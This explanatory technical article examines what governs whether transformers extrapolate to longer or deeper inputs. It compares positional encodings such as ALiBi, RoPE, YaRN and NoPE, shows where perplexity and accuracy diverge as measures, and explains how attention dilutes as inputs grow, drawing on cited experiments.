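# What determines whether transformers extrapolate to longer or deeper inputs

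## What does it mean for a transformer to extrapolate?

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Developers train them on inputs up to some maximum length, because the amount of computation grows with the square of the length. The problems in the training text also take a limited number of steps to solve. Users supply longer documents and problems that take more steps. A transformer extrapolates if it still works on these inputs. Some transformers work far past the limits of their training, while others fail a few dozen words beyond them.

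### How a transformer processes text

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns each token a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, keeping one per token. Within each layer, a step called attention carries information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

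Attention is a kind of soft lookup. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the layer compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each token $j$. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results), scaled by the number of entries $d$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

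A function called the softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_t e^{s_{it}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the first token a weight of about 79% and each of the others a little under 11%.

Language models add a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity and so its weight to zero. Each token can then use information only from itself and earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts each token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the matrices to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. The mask stops the network from copying that token from the next position, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 real predictions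 in one pass. To write text, the model picks a next token from the probabilities, appends it and runs again.

The score formula does not include token positions. A single attention layer gives the full stop the same output in "dog bites man." and "man bites dog.", because a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. The causal mask gives a deeper network some information about order, since the first token can attend to one token and the hundredth to a hundred. Most models still add a positional encoding, which gives the network each token's position or the distance between tokens.

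The functions in a transformer layer also do not depend on input length, as Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) point out in *Train Short, Test Long*. A model trained on 1,000-token texts will therefore run on 10,000-token ones, unless its positional encoding has no entry for position 1,001. However, its output may not be good.

### Longer inputs and deeper problems

Length extrapolation is good performance on inputs longer than any in training. Press and colleagues defined it roughly this way for language models. Most papers, including *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026), now call it length generalization. In-distribution inputs come from the same range as the training data.

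Depth extrapolation is good performance on problems that need more dependent steps than any in training. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, use the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". One lookup gives John Lennon, a second gives Yoko Ono, and the second cannot start until the first has finished. Each such lookup is a hop. In general, a $k$-hop question names a starting entity and $k$ relations, and the answer lies at the end of the chain

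$$(h, r_1, i_1),\ (i_1, r_2, i_2),\ \ldots,\ (i_{k-1}, r_k, t)$$

where $h$ is the start, $t$ the answer and each $i$ an intermediate entity that the question leaves out. Training on up to five hops and testing on ten measures depth extrapolation. The ten-hop question is only eleven tokens long in their set-up, and Kohli and colleagues call the property conceptually distinct from length generalization.

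Input length and depth can vary independently. Suppose a 100,000-word novel mentions once that the lighthouse keeper was born in 1962, and someone asks for the year. The input is long, but one lookup answers the question. Now suppose a list gives, in shuffled order, twelve facts of the form "Ada reports to Ben", and someone asks who stands twelve levels above Ada. The input is only about a hundred tokens long, but the answer takes twelve lookups, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before.

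Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran a small version of both tests on transformers with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers), trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. In the long, shallow test, five sentences gave five people's birth years, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and the question asked for one of the years. The models scored above 97% with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text. In the short, deep test, three sentences gave three people's birth years, three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the question asked for the birth year of one of these others. Answering required two hops in about 100 tokens. The best models scored about 50%, and smaller transformers stayed close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

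These were base models with no later training in reasoning, and they had to answer immediately, so their scores don't show what current commercial systems can do. Both tests stayed within the training length. Allen-Zhu also ran the easier one-hop test with 5,000 tokens of filler, just past that length, and the standard transformers' scores fell to between 0 and 2.6%. They failed the two-hop question even when the input was very short.

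The literature does not always distinguish between length and depth. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained models on logical statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements that need longer proofs. They define a task's depth as the number of proof steps, so this is a test of depth, but they call it length generalization. There is some reason for the overlap, because a model that writes out its proof produces more text for each extra step, so a deeper problem also becomes a longer one.

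A model can do more reasoning without processing longer sequences. In the Sudoku experiments of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the model works in segments and carries a summary from one to the next. The segments stay about as long as in training, while the total amount of reasoning varies by orders of magnitude. The paper treats this as different from length generalization and considerably easier.

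### Why short examples cannot settle the outcome

Consider strings made of the letters a and b, and two rules for accepting a string:

- It has more a's than b's.
- It has more a's than b's among its first ten symbols.

The two rules agree on all 2,046 strings of one to ten symbols, so a network could train on every one, make no mistakes, and still compute either rule. The rules first disagree at eleven symbols. If the first ten symbols are evenly split and the eleventh is an a, the first rule accepts the string and the second rejects it. This happens for 252 of the 2,048 strings of that length, about 12%. For very long random strings the rules disagree about half the time, because the first ten symbols have almost no effect on the total.

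More data of the same kind does not help, because no string of up to ten symbols counts against either rule. Training on strings of up to twenty symbols would eliminate the second rule, but its cousin, "among the first twenty symbols", would survive. Any finite training length leaves some rival standing. Which rule the network ends up with depends on something other than the data's verdict, namely which of the fitting rules the architecture and the training procedure favour. (One proposal, that they favour rules with a short program, comes up later.)

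Experiments with real networks show the same ambiguity. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many transformers to classify strings of parentheses, on data that fit two rules equally well: the string has as many opening as closing parentheses, or the parentheses nest properly. It then tested them on 1,000 strings like "))((", which have matching counts but don't nest properly. *Patterning* (2026) reports that, on the same task, separately trained models cluster around one rule or the other, in proportions that depend on the architecture, the regularisation (penalties that keep the learned numbers small, for instance) and the random starting point. In both this task and length extrapolation, the training data fit more than one rule, but the experiment bears on length extrapolation only by analogy because its test strings differ from the training strings in kind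 rather than length.

Whether a transformer extrapolates can depend on chance alone. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained 30 copies of a model on one grammar task, changing only the seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. All 30 were stable on data like the training data. But on sentences where a rule based on word order and a rule based on sentence structure give different answers, accuracy swung widely during training and varied greatly between seeds.

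*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tests length directly, using models trained on sequences of swaps. Each extra swap lengthens the input and may add a step, so the test mixes length with depth. An ordinary seven-layer transformer got 28.1% of sequences with 11 to 19 swaps entirely right, and none with 20 to 40. A model that applies one layer repeatedly, trained with about the same amount of computation, scored 90.6% and 4.6%. Both models had the same training data, so the gap came from the architecture, but it was much smaller on the longer sequences.

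### Stable loss and correct answers

There are two common ways to check whether a model still works on long inputs, and they can give opposite verdicts.

The first is prediction loss on long text, which researchers usually report as perplexity. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes at position $i$, then over $n$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

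The average inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to guessing evenly among ten options. *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation* (Qin, Zhong and Deng, 2023) defines extrapolation entirely by perplexity, which at every longer length must differ only by a small fraction from its value at the training length. The other test is to give the model long problems and count its correct answers.

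A model's perplexity can stay flat on longer texts even if the model can't use distant information, because most words are predictable from the few hundred words before them. Qin and colleagues prove that when a model's positional encoding makes attention fade fast enough with distance, the model behaves much like one with a sliding window, in which only nearby tokens affect the output. Such a model extrapolates by their definition, since its perplexity stays flat however long the text is, but it can't report what the first page of a long document said.

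Averaging the loss over all tokens hides failures to use distant context. Suppose exactly one token in a 10,000-token text, say a name, depends on something far back, and the model gives that name a probability of 0.001 when it should give 0.9. The total loss rises by $\ln 900 \approx 6.8$, but the average rises by only 0.00068. A perplexity of 7 becomes about 7.005, a change nobody would notice, even though the model gets the name wrong.

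Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a stronger result for the task of copying a string of bits. If a transformer with one of the usual positional encodings copies some string with complete certainty, however far the string continues, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly. Its loss on the strings it copies wrongly tends to zero as they lengthen, because changing one token in a long enough input barely changes the output. They tested this on a small transformer and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a string of 0s and a string of 0s that ends in a 1. As the strings grew, the probability of correctly copying the final 1 collapsed, while the losses on the two strings drew together.

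Real long-context methods can also have good perplexity without generalising to longer inputs. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) found that LM-Infinite keeps a good perplexity at 32,000 tokens but fails to generalise beyond 4,000, because it attends to a window of only 4,000 tokens. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) tested Llama-2-7B, which was trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens, on long lists of short sums. Past the training length, its perplexity rose above 100. Rescaling the positions to fit the trained range lowered perplexity to 4.39 at 8,192 tokens and 15.38 at 16,384, but few of the answers were exactly right. At 16,384 tokens, the perplexity on the answers alone was about 16, worse than the 10 that comes from picking digits at random.

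Perplexity can improve on longer inputs even if the model doesn't use more context than it saw in training. Press and colleagues trained a model with their own position encoding, ALiBi, on 512 tokens, and its perplexity fell from 19.73 to 18.40 when they tested it on stretches of 3,072. Evaluators cut a long text into stretches, and the first tokens of each stretch are hard to predict because they have almost nothing before them. Longer stretches mean fewer such tokens, which lowers the average perplexity. Press and colleagues attribute ALiBi's advantage over an older encoding largely to this effect, and leave better use of long histories to later work.

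Perplexity seems to be a fair guide to long-text comprehension when comparing closely related models, but a poor one when the models are unrelated or a method cuts off distant tokens. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which different models' perplexity on long text failed to track their comprehension of it, and a fourth in which the two correlated well. The fourth compared several ways of extending a single base model. The controlled study likewise found a general correlation among methods that keep full attention.

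The number of correct answers also depends on the task. A popular test hides one odd sentence, such as a "magic number", in a long document and asks for it. The benchmark *RULER* (2024) tested 17 language models on this task and on harder ones, including tracing a chain of links and aggregating information from the whole text, at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models found the hidden sentence perfectly, but almost all of them got worse at the other tasks as the input grew. Allen-Zhu suggests that the popular test is so easy because the hidden sentence, unlike an ordinary fact such as a birth year in a biography, stands out from its surroundings.

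## Which ways of encoding position carry over to longer inputs?

Some positional encodings are undefined past the training length. Others produce values that did not occur in training, and a few keep reusing values that did. The survey *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) divides encodings into absolute ones, which represent each position separately, and relative ones, which represent the distance between two tokens.

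### Absolute positions

The simplest encoding is a table with one learned vector per position. Before the first layer, the model adds the vector $p_i$ to the vector $x_i$ of the token at position $i$. GPT-3 worked this way. A table with 2,048 rows has no vector for position 2,049, so the model can't process a token there.

The original transformer of 2017 could also use a fixed formula, which fills $p_i$ with sine and cosine waves of different speeds:

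$$p_i = \left[\ldots,\ \sin\frac{i}{10000^{2m/d}},\ \cos\frac{i}{10000^{2m/d}},\ \ldots\right], \qquad m = 0, \ldots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector. This sinusoidal encoding is defined for every position $i$, and "Attention Is All You Need" speculated that it might extrapolate to longer inputs. In practice it hardly does. The fast waves repeat every few tokens, so their values stay within the range seen in training, but the slow waves reach values that never occurred in training. Press and colleagues trained a model on sequences of 512 tokens, and its perplexity improved for about 20 extra tokens, held steady up to about 50, and then got worse.

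Randomised positions change the training instead of the formula. The trainer numbers a 20-token example with 20 increasing numbers drawn at random from a much larger range, say 1 to 2,048, instead of 1 to 20. A 500-token test input then uses only position numbers that the model has seen in training, though never so many at once. However, the gap between two numbers no longer gives the distance between the tokens. A milder version shifts all positions in an example by the same random offset, which preserves distances. Zhao and colleagues judge that this helps extrapolation only a little.

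### Biases that depend on distance

Each attention layer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads, and each head has its own learned matrices. A relative bias adds a number to a head's score that depends only on how far back the other token is:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b(i-j)$$

An early relative encoding, from 2018, added a learned vector to the key and treated every distance above a maximum as equal to that maximum. Google's T5 model simplified this to one learned number, or bias, for each range of distances. In one version of T5, a single bias covers every distance above 128 tokens, so every distance in a longer input falls in a range the model was trained on. For example, a token 5,000 places back gets the bias that the model learned from tokens a few hundred places back.

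ALiBi, the encoding that Press and colleagues proposed, learns nothing. Its bias is a straight line:

$$b(i-j) = -m\,(i-j)$$

The slope $m$ differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are $\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \ldots, \tfrac1{256}$. In the head with the smallest slope, the penalty lowers the score of a token 1,000 places back by 3.9, which divides its weight by about 50. At 10,000 places, the penalty is 39, which divides the weight by about $10^{17}$. Although a penalty that large never occurred in training, weights of practically zero did.

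### RoPE and the unseen angles

RoPE, the encoding in most current language models, splits each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $m$ turns by $\theta_m$ radians per token:

$$\theta_m = b^{-2m/d}, \qquad m = 0, \ldots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

The base $b$ is often 10,000. If the query's arrow turns by $i\theta_m$ and the key's by $j\theta_m$, the angle between them changes by $(i-j)\theta_m$, so the score depends on distance alone:

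$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_m \lVert q_i^{(m)} \rVert\, \lVert k_j^{(m)} \rVert \cos\big(\phi_m + (i-j)\,\theta_m\big)$$

Here $\phi_m$ is the angle between the two arrows before any rotation.

For example, in a head with 128 dimensions, the fastest of the 64 pairs turns one radian per token, so it completes about 650 full turns within a training length of 4,096 tokens. The slowest pair turns $10000^{-126/128} \approx 0.000115$ radians per token, so it covers 0.47 radians in training, less than a tenth of a full turn. Over 32,768 tokens it covers 3.8 radians, and the angles past 0.47 did not occur in training.

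The new angles can reverse a match's effect on the score. Suppose the slowest pair's arrows start out aligned, so that this pair contributes its maximum to the score. Over the trained distances the cosine only falls from 1 to 0.89, so the match raises the score by nearly the same amount throughout. At a distance of 32,768 tokens the cosine is −0.80, so the same match lowers the score. In this example, the new angles come from the 18 of 64 pairs that never complete a turn in training.

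### Bringing the angles back into range

The trouble comes from angles that are too large, so position interpolation shrinks them. It multiplies every position by the training length divided by the new length. To extend the length from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it multiplies by $\tfrac18$, so token 32,768 gets the angles that token 4,096 had before.

However, this also slows the fast pairs, which distinguish neighbouring tokens. With aligned arrows, the fastest pair gives a cosine of 0.54 for the previous token and −0.42 for the one before that. After interpolation, the cosines are 0.992 and 0.969, so the gap between them is about a fortieth of what it was.

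NTK-aware scaling leaves the fastest pair alone and slows the others progressively. To extend the length by a factor $k$, it raises the base:

$$b' = b\, k^{d/(d-2)}$$

For $k = 8$, the base rises from 10,000 to about 82,700. The slowest pair then turns exactly eight times more slowly, while the fastest is unchanged. The pairs in between slow by intermediate factors, and some of the slower ones still exceed their trained range.

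YaRN removes the overshoot by treating each pair according to how many turns it made in training. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, set out the rule. With $r_m = L\theta_m / 2\pi$ turns over a training length of $L$, the new speed is

$$\theta'_m = \theta_m \left(\tfrac1k + w_m\big(1 - \tfrac1k\big)\right), \qquad w_m = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_m - 1}{31},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. Pairs that made less than one turn slow down by the full factor $k$, pairs that made more than 32 turns keep their speed, and the rest slow down by a smaller factor. In the example, 18 pairs slow down eightfold, 21 keep their speed, and 25 slow down by less than eightfold. YaRN also multiplies all scores by $(0.1 \ln k + 1)^2$, about 1.46 here, because attention spreads out as the input grows.

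The table follows three of the 64 pairs, numbered from 0 (fastest) to 63 (slowest). All angles are in radians.

| | Pair 0: turn per token | Pair 55: largest angle | Pair 63: largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 4,096 tokens | 1 | 1.50 | 0.47 |
| RoPE unchanged, 32,768 tokens | 1 | 11.97 | 3.78 |
| Position interpolation | 0.125 | 1.50 | 0.47 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 1 | 1.95 | 0.47 |
| YaRN | 1 | 1.50 | 0.47 |

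YaRN has a drawback that this table doesn't show. The slowed pairs now separate two tokens eight places apart only as well as they once separated neighbours. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Llama-3-8B, which has a native length of 8,000 tokens. Extending the model to 64,000 tokens with YaRN lowered its score on the RULER benchmark at the native length from 82.4 to 75.8. At 64,000 tokens, it scored only 12.8.

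Wang and colleagues argue that one rescaling can't suit every head. A head that gathers information from the whole text needs slower rotation, while a head that always attends to the previous token drifts away from that token if its rotation slows. They gave each head its own rotation speeds and its own multiplier on the attention scores, and tuned only these numbers on 100 long samples. Llama-3-8B then scored 82.1 at 8,000 tokens and 51.9 at 64,000. The fix was much less complete on the smaller SmolLM-2-1.7B, whose score at 8,000 tokens still fell from 48.5 to 30.1. In practice, developers usually combine rescaling with further training on long text.

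### Leaving position out

A NoPE model has no positional encoding, so it receives no unfamiliar position numbers past the training length. It can still recover order from the causal mask, as Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved by construction in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. In their construction, one head in the first layer attends equally to all tokens so far, and the start token has the value 1 while every other token has the value 0. At position $t$ the head outputs the average, $1/t$, which the feed-forward network can turn into $t$. In later layers, a query at position $t$ containing $(1, -t)$ and a key at position $j$ containing $(j, 1)$ have the dot product $j - t$, the negative of the distance between them. A NoPE model can therefore implement something like ALiBi.

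The construction also suggests how NoPE could fail. Past the training length, $1/t$ is smaller than any value in training, and neighbouring values get very close. At positions 1,000 and 1,001, they differ by about one millionth. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained models, NoPE's were most like those of the T5 bias.

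Leaving out positional encoding (NoPE) raises loss within the training length. Wang and colleagues trained four model designs with each of five encodings, and NoPE had the highest loss in all four designs. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss was 2.491 with NoPE, 2.452 with RoPE and 2.451 with ALiBi.

### The early comparisons

Press and colleagues' paper from 2021 made the case that the encoding decides whether a model extrapolates. They trained the same 16-layer model on Wikipedia text in stretches of 512 tokens, changing only the encoding, and measured perplexity on longer stretches:

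| Test length | Sinusoidal | RoPE | T5 bias | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.05 | 20.07 | 19.65 | 19.73 |
| 1,012 | 43.54 | 21.37 | 18.79 | 18.73 |
| 3,512 | 178.97 | 35.54 | 22.91 | 18.40 |
| 12,512 | 373.17 | 69.70 | 64.94 | 18.31 |

The four models performed almost equally at the training length but very differently beyond it. ALiBi also worked in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, though that model's perplexity was best at about twice the training length. ALiBi's practical appeal was more efficient training. When Press and colleagues tested models on 2,048 tokens, an ALiBi model trained on 1,024 tokens slightly outperformed a sinusoidal one trained on 2,048, and it reached a given perplexity 11% faster.

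Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether the ranking also holds on tasks with right and wrong answers. They trained models of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. For most tasks, they trained on lengths up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. They used three seeds for each combination of task and encoding, and counted only exactly correct answers. Nearly all the models were close to perfect at trained lengths. On longer examples, the T5 bias was the best of the explicit encodings, ALiBi came in the middle, and RoPE did only slightly better than sinusoidal positions. NoPE, which has no explicit position encoding, matched or beat them all. The main result is an average rank over the tasks, which does not show how large the gaps were, and no encoding was best on every task.

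At a larger scale NoPE's advantage shrinks. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on code, with a training length of 1,024 tokens. For one group of documents, of 4,000 to 4,250 tokens, perplexity on the last tokens went as follows:

| Context length | NoPE | ALiBi | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.86 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| 1,400 | 2.81 | 3.06 | 159 |
| 1,800 | 27.2 | 13.5 | 1,115 |
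| 2,560 | 414 | 129 | 960 |

NoPE and ALiBi had both already failed at 1,800 tokens, although the paper's text describes them as generalising to that length. NoPE was useful only up to about one and a half times the training length. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) found much the same with 1.1-billion-parameter models trained at a length of 2,048 tokens. NoPE matched RoPE up to that length and still failed beyond it, though with a smaller error than RoPE. The ALiBi column is harder to explain, since Press and colleagues' model of the same size stayed stable to 10,000 tokens. The two experiments used different text and measured perplexity differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

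*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives another reason for caution about the ranking. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested absolute positions at places that had never appeared in training, so their result doesn't separate whether the network can cope with an unfamiliar vector from whether absolute positions help it find the right rule. When every position appeared during training, as in the later paper, absolute positions did better than NoPE in both theory and experiments, because NoPE's positional signal, such as $1/t$, supports fewer uses of position than a separate vector for each place. NoPE may therefore have won in 2023 more because the other encodings produced unfamiliar inputs than because of any strength of its own.

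### Learned frequencies and mixed layers

Two studies from 2026 change RoPE itself and suggest different conclusions. Karypis and colleagues introduced LeRoPE, which multiplies the rotation speed of each pair of dimensions by a learned number, adding 32 parameters to the whole model. They trained models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens. LeRoPE had the lowest perplexity at every size, and at the largest size ordinary RoPE would need 3.4% more computation to match it.

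Past the training length, though, LeRoPE did worse than RoPE. Training had almost stopped the slowest pairs and had made one middle pair dominant. Karypis and colleagues found that this pair takes about 2.2 times the training length to complete a turn. Its contribution to the score stays at or below zero for the first half-turn, so it lowers the scores of distant tokens within the training length. At about 1.1 times the training length, the contribution turns positive and starts to raise scores instead. Rescaling this pair alone prevented the collapse. With YaRN applied to all the pairs, LeRoPE was again slightly better than RoPE, with a perplexity of 8.78 against 8.86 on tokens 2,048 to 4,095.

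Press and colleagues had found a similar problem with ALiBi. When they let the model learn the slopes, it no longer extrapolated well. In both cases, training fit the encoding to distances up to the training length and did not constrain its behavior at longer ones.

Huo and Li (2026), in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, instead limit what RoPE has to cover. Their small model has eight layers. Six of them use a sliding window of 256 tokens, and the other two attend to the whole input with no positional encoding. In the window layers, periodic RoPE (P-RoPE) restarts the position count every $W = 256$ tokens:

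$$\varphi(t) = t \bmod W$$

The restart creates an error. If a query stands just after a restart and a key just before it, their true distance $\Delta$ becomes $\Delta - W$, which is a different rotation. The harmonic version (HP-RoPE) avoids this by choosing speeds at which every pair makes a whole number of turns in a window:

$$\theta_m = \frac{2\pi n_m}{W}, \qquad n_m \in \{1, 2, \ldots, 48\}$$

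A shift of 256 tokens then brings every arrow back to where it was.

Huo and Li trained these models on 768 tokens and tested them on up to 16,000. On held-out text at 16,000 tokens, perplexity was 7.2 for the harmonic version, 8.1 for the plain periodic one, 20.7 for RoPE with YaRN and 62.9 for unmodified RoPE. They also hid a five-digit number in the text and checked whether the model gave it a higher probability than seven random alternatives. The success rate was at least 99% for both periodic versions, around 40% at best for YaRN, and 13 to 14% for unmodified RoPE, about the same as guessing.

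The results are striking, but Huo and Li's explanation is doubtful. They attribute RoPE's failure to rotation angles that grow with position beyond the trained range. Yet these models use RoPE only within 256-token windows, and its effect on attention scores depends only on the distance between tokens. No distance in a window exceeds 255, so ordinary RoPE should give the same scores at token 16,000 as at token 700. Something else must explain the difference between the versions, perhaps rounding errors at large angles or a difference in what the two NoPE layers learned. Long-range retrieval depends on those layers, since six windows of 256 tokens can carry information across only about 1,500 tokens.

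Still, combining the two kinds of layer makes sense, because local layers can keep exact word order over distances covered in training, while NoPE layers find distant tokens by content. The evidence for this particular design comes from one small model family, and Huo and Li leave larger models to future work.

### Is a good encoding enough?

Press and colleagues concluded that extrapolation "can be enabled by just changing the position method", and their table supports this for perplexity. But the perplexity of their method, ALiBi, stays flat on longer inputs partly because ALiBi ignores distant tokens.

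The slopes already suggest it. If all the tokens match the query equally well, even the gentlest of the eight heads puts 99% of its weight on the nearest 1,180 tokens or so, however long the input is. Qin and colleagues give the general condition. Their proof that attention behaves like a sliding window applies whenever the biases fall fast enough for this sum to stay finite:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} e^{b(n)} < \infty$$

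For ALiBi, the sum is a geometric series, so it always converges. A distant token could overcome the distance penalty only if its key matched the query much better, and the size of the query and key vectors limits how well they can match. Qin and colleagues also found that a wide enough ordinary sliding window reached about the same perplexity as ALiBi.

An appendix by Press and colleagues has the most direct evidence that an ALiBi model may not benefit from more context than it was trained on. They retested their models by moving along the text one token at a time, so that every prediction had the full context. The ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 17.98 with 512 tokens of context and 18.30 with 3,072, so six times as much context did not help. The extra text did contain useful information, because an ALiBi model trained on 3,072 tokens had a perplexity of 16.96 with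 3,072 tokens of context.

Press and colleagues argue that ALiBi is still useful. The alternatives are to cut a long text into separate pieces, which is fast but less accurate, or to slide a window along it, which recomputes the same tokens many times. ALiBi is nearly as accurate as the sliding window and as fast as using separate pieces. Qin and colleagues found that sliding the window took about 44 times as long as either of the other methods. This is a good argument for using ALiBi to process long text quickly, but not when the task depends on distant tokens.

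Unlike ALiBi's bias, the T5 bias stops changing beyond a certain distance, so the sum above diverges and distant tokens stay within reach. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that some heads in a trained T5 model mask distant tokens while others attend to them, and on their tasks the T5 bias usually beat ALiBi. But in the token-by-token test, its perplexity rose from 17.92 with 512 tokens of context to 30.77 with 3,072. Every distance above the maximum used a bias learned in training, but perplexity still rose because each head had to divide its attention among six times as many tokens.

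## Why does attention weaken as the input grows?

The softmax denominator has one positive term for every token that a head can attend to. Each new token adds a term, so even an irrelevant token takes weight from all the others. This effect is called attention dilution, or dispersion or fading in some papers. It does not depend on unfamiliar positions, so it can harm a model even when its positional encoding works well on longer inputs, as happened with the T5 bias.

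### How fast the weight falls

Suppose the relevant token's score is higher than each of the other $n-1$ scores by a gap $\Delta$. Its weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

For a gap of 8, $e^{\Delta}$ is about 2,981. The relevant token gets a weight of 0.97 among 100 tokens, 0.23 among 10,000 and 0.003 among a million. To keep a weight of 0.9, the gap would have to be $\ln(9(n-1))$, which is 6.8 at 100 tokens, 11.4 at 10,000 and 16.0 at a million.

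A model with fixed weights can't keep widening the gap between its highest and lowest attention scores as the input grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this for transformers with a finite vocabulary. The first layer receives vectors from a finite list, so their size has a limit. Feed-forward networks are continuous, so limited inputs give limited outputs. Attention outputs a weighted average, which can't be larger than the largest vector in it. Queries, keys and the scores computed from them therefore have a maximum size in every layer, however long the input is. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no token's attention weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$ in an input of $n$ tokens. RoPE doesn't remove this limit, because it rotates vectors without changing their length. ALiBi's penalties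 grow without limit as tokens get farther apart, so they can keep widening the gap, but only by shutting out distant tokens.

The proof shows that dilution must eventually occur, but not at what input length. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread in Gemma 2B was 5.7, which limits any one token to about 7% of the weight. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, at which one token could have 72% of the weight among a million tokens. The widest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.7, at which one token could have nearly all the weight at any length now in use.

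Training does little to widen the gap between the relevant token's attention score and the other scores beyond what the training length requires. If the training texts have 100 tokens, a gap of 8 already gives the relevant token 97% of the weight, so a wider gap would barely lower the loss.

### Tasks that need every token

Dilution harms tasks whose answer depends on a fixed number of tokens, such as finding the largest number in a list. It does not harm averaging, because each of $n$ items should get a weight of $1/n$, and equal scores produce these weights at any length.

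Majority works the same way. If each a has the value 1 and each b the value −1, a head that attends equally to all of them outputs 0.2 whenever 60% are a's, whether the string has 100 symbols or 100,000. A narrow majority is harder, since the output for 501 a's and 500 b's is only about 0.001. Counting is harder still, because 60 a's out of 100 and 600 out of 1,000 give the same average.

Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What's Missing*, studied a task where attending equally to everything is a good strategy, but the signal still shrinks as the input grows. The model reads a list of tokens without repeats and must give equal probability to every token that is missing. They proved that if a one-layer model with equal attention separates missing tokens from present ones by a margin $C$ on lists of one and two tokens, and meets a balance condition, it also separates them on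 every longer list. However, the guaranteed margin at length $s$ is only $2C/s$.

Zsámboki and colleagues then trained 260,000 small models on lists of 2 to 17 tokens and tested them on longer lists of up to 32 tokens. In the best models, the most probable token was almost always a missing one, but the probabilities were not perfectly even. They also trained models on the first 15 to 59 moves of random Othello games and tested them on whole games. Averaging a model's weights over training improved the results in both experiments, but it addresses noisy training rather than dilution. Dropout, their proposed remedy for dilution, helped only on the lists, so the Othello result gives little evidence about whether dilution was the problem there.

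### Dilution in trained models

Two studies trained one-layer, one-head models on at most 16 items and tested them on up to 16,384. The order of the items didn't matter, which rules out positional encoding as the cause. Veličković and colleagues asked for a property of the largest item. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, used a similar task and a dictionary lookup, in which the model finds the entry that matches a query. Accuracy in percent was:

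| Items | Largest item (Veličković) | Largest item (Li) | Dictionary lookup (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| 256 | 81.3 | 93.7 | 89.5 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 78.0 | 67.6 |
| 4,096 | 22.6 | 44.2 | 38.7 |
| 16,384 | 12.4 | 20.8 | 17.8 |

The decline is gradual, unlike the sudden failures that unseen positions cause. In Veličković and colleagues' model, attention focused sharply on the largest item at the set sizes used in training, but spread towards equal weights as the set grew.

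Dilution probably explains only part of the largest-item results. If the values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the top two differ on average by about 1/17 in a set of 16 and 1/16,385 in a set of 16,384. The gap between their scores should shrink too, so the task itself gets harder.

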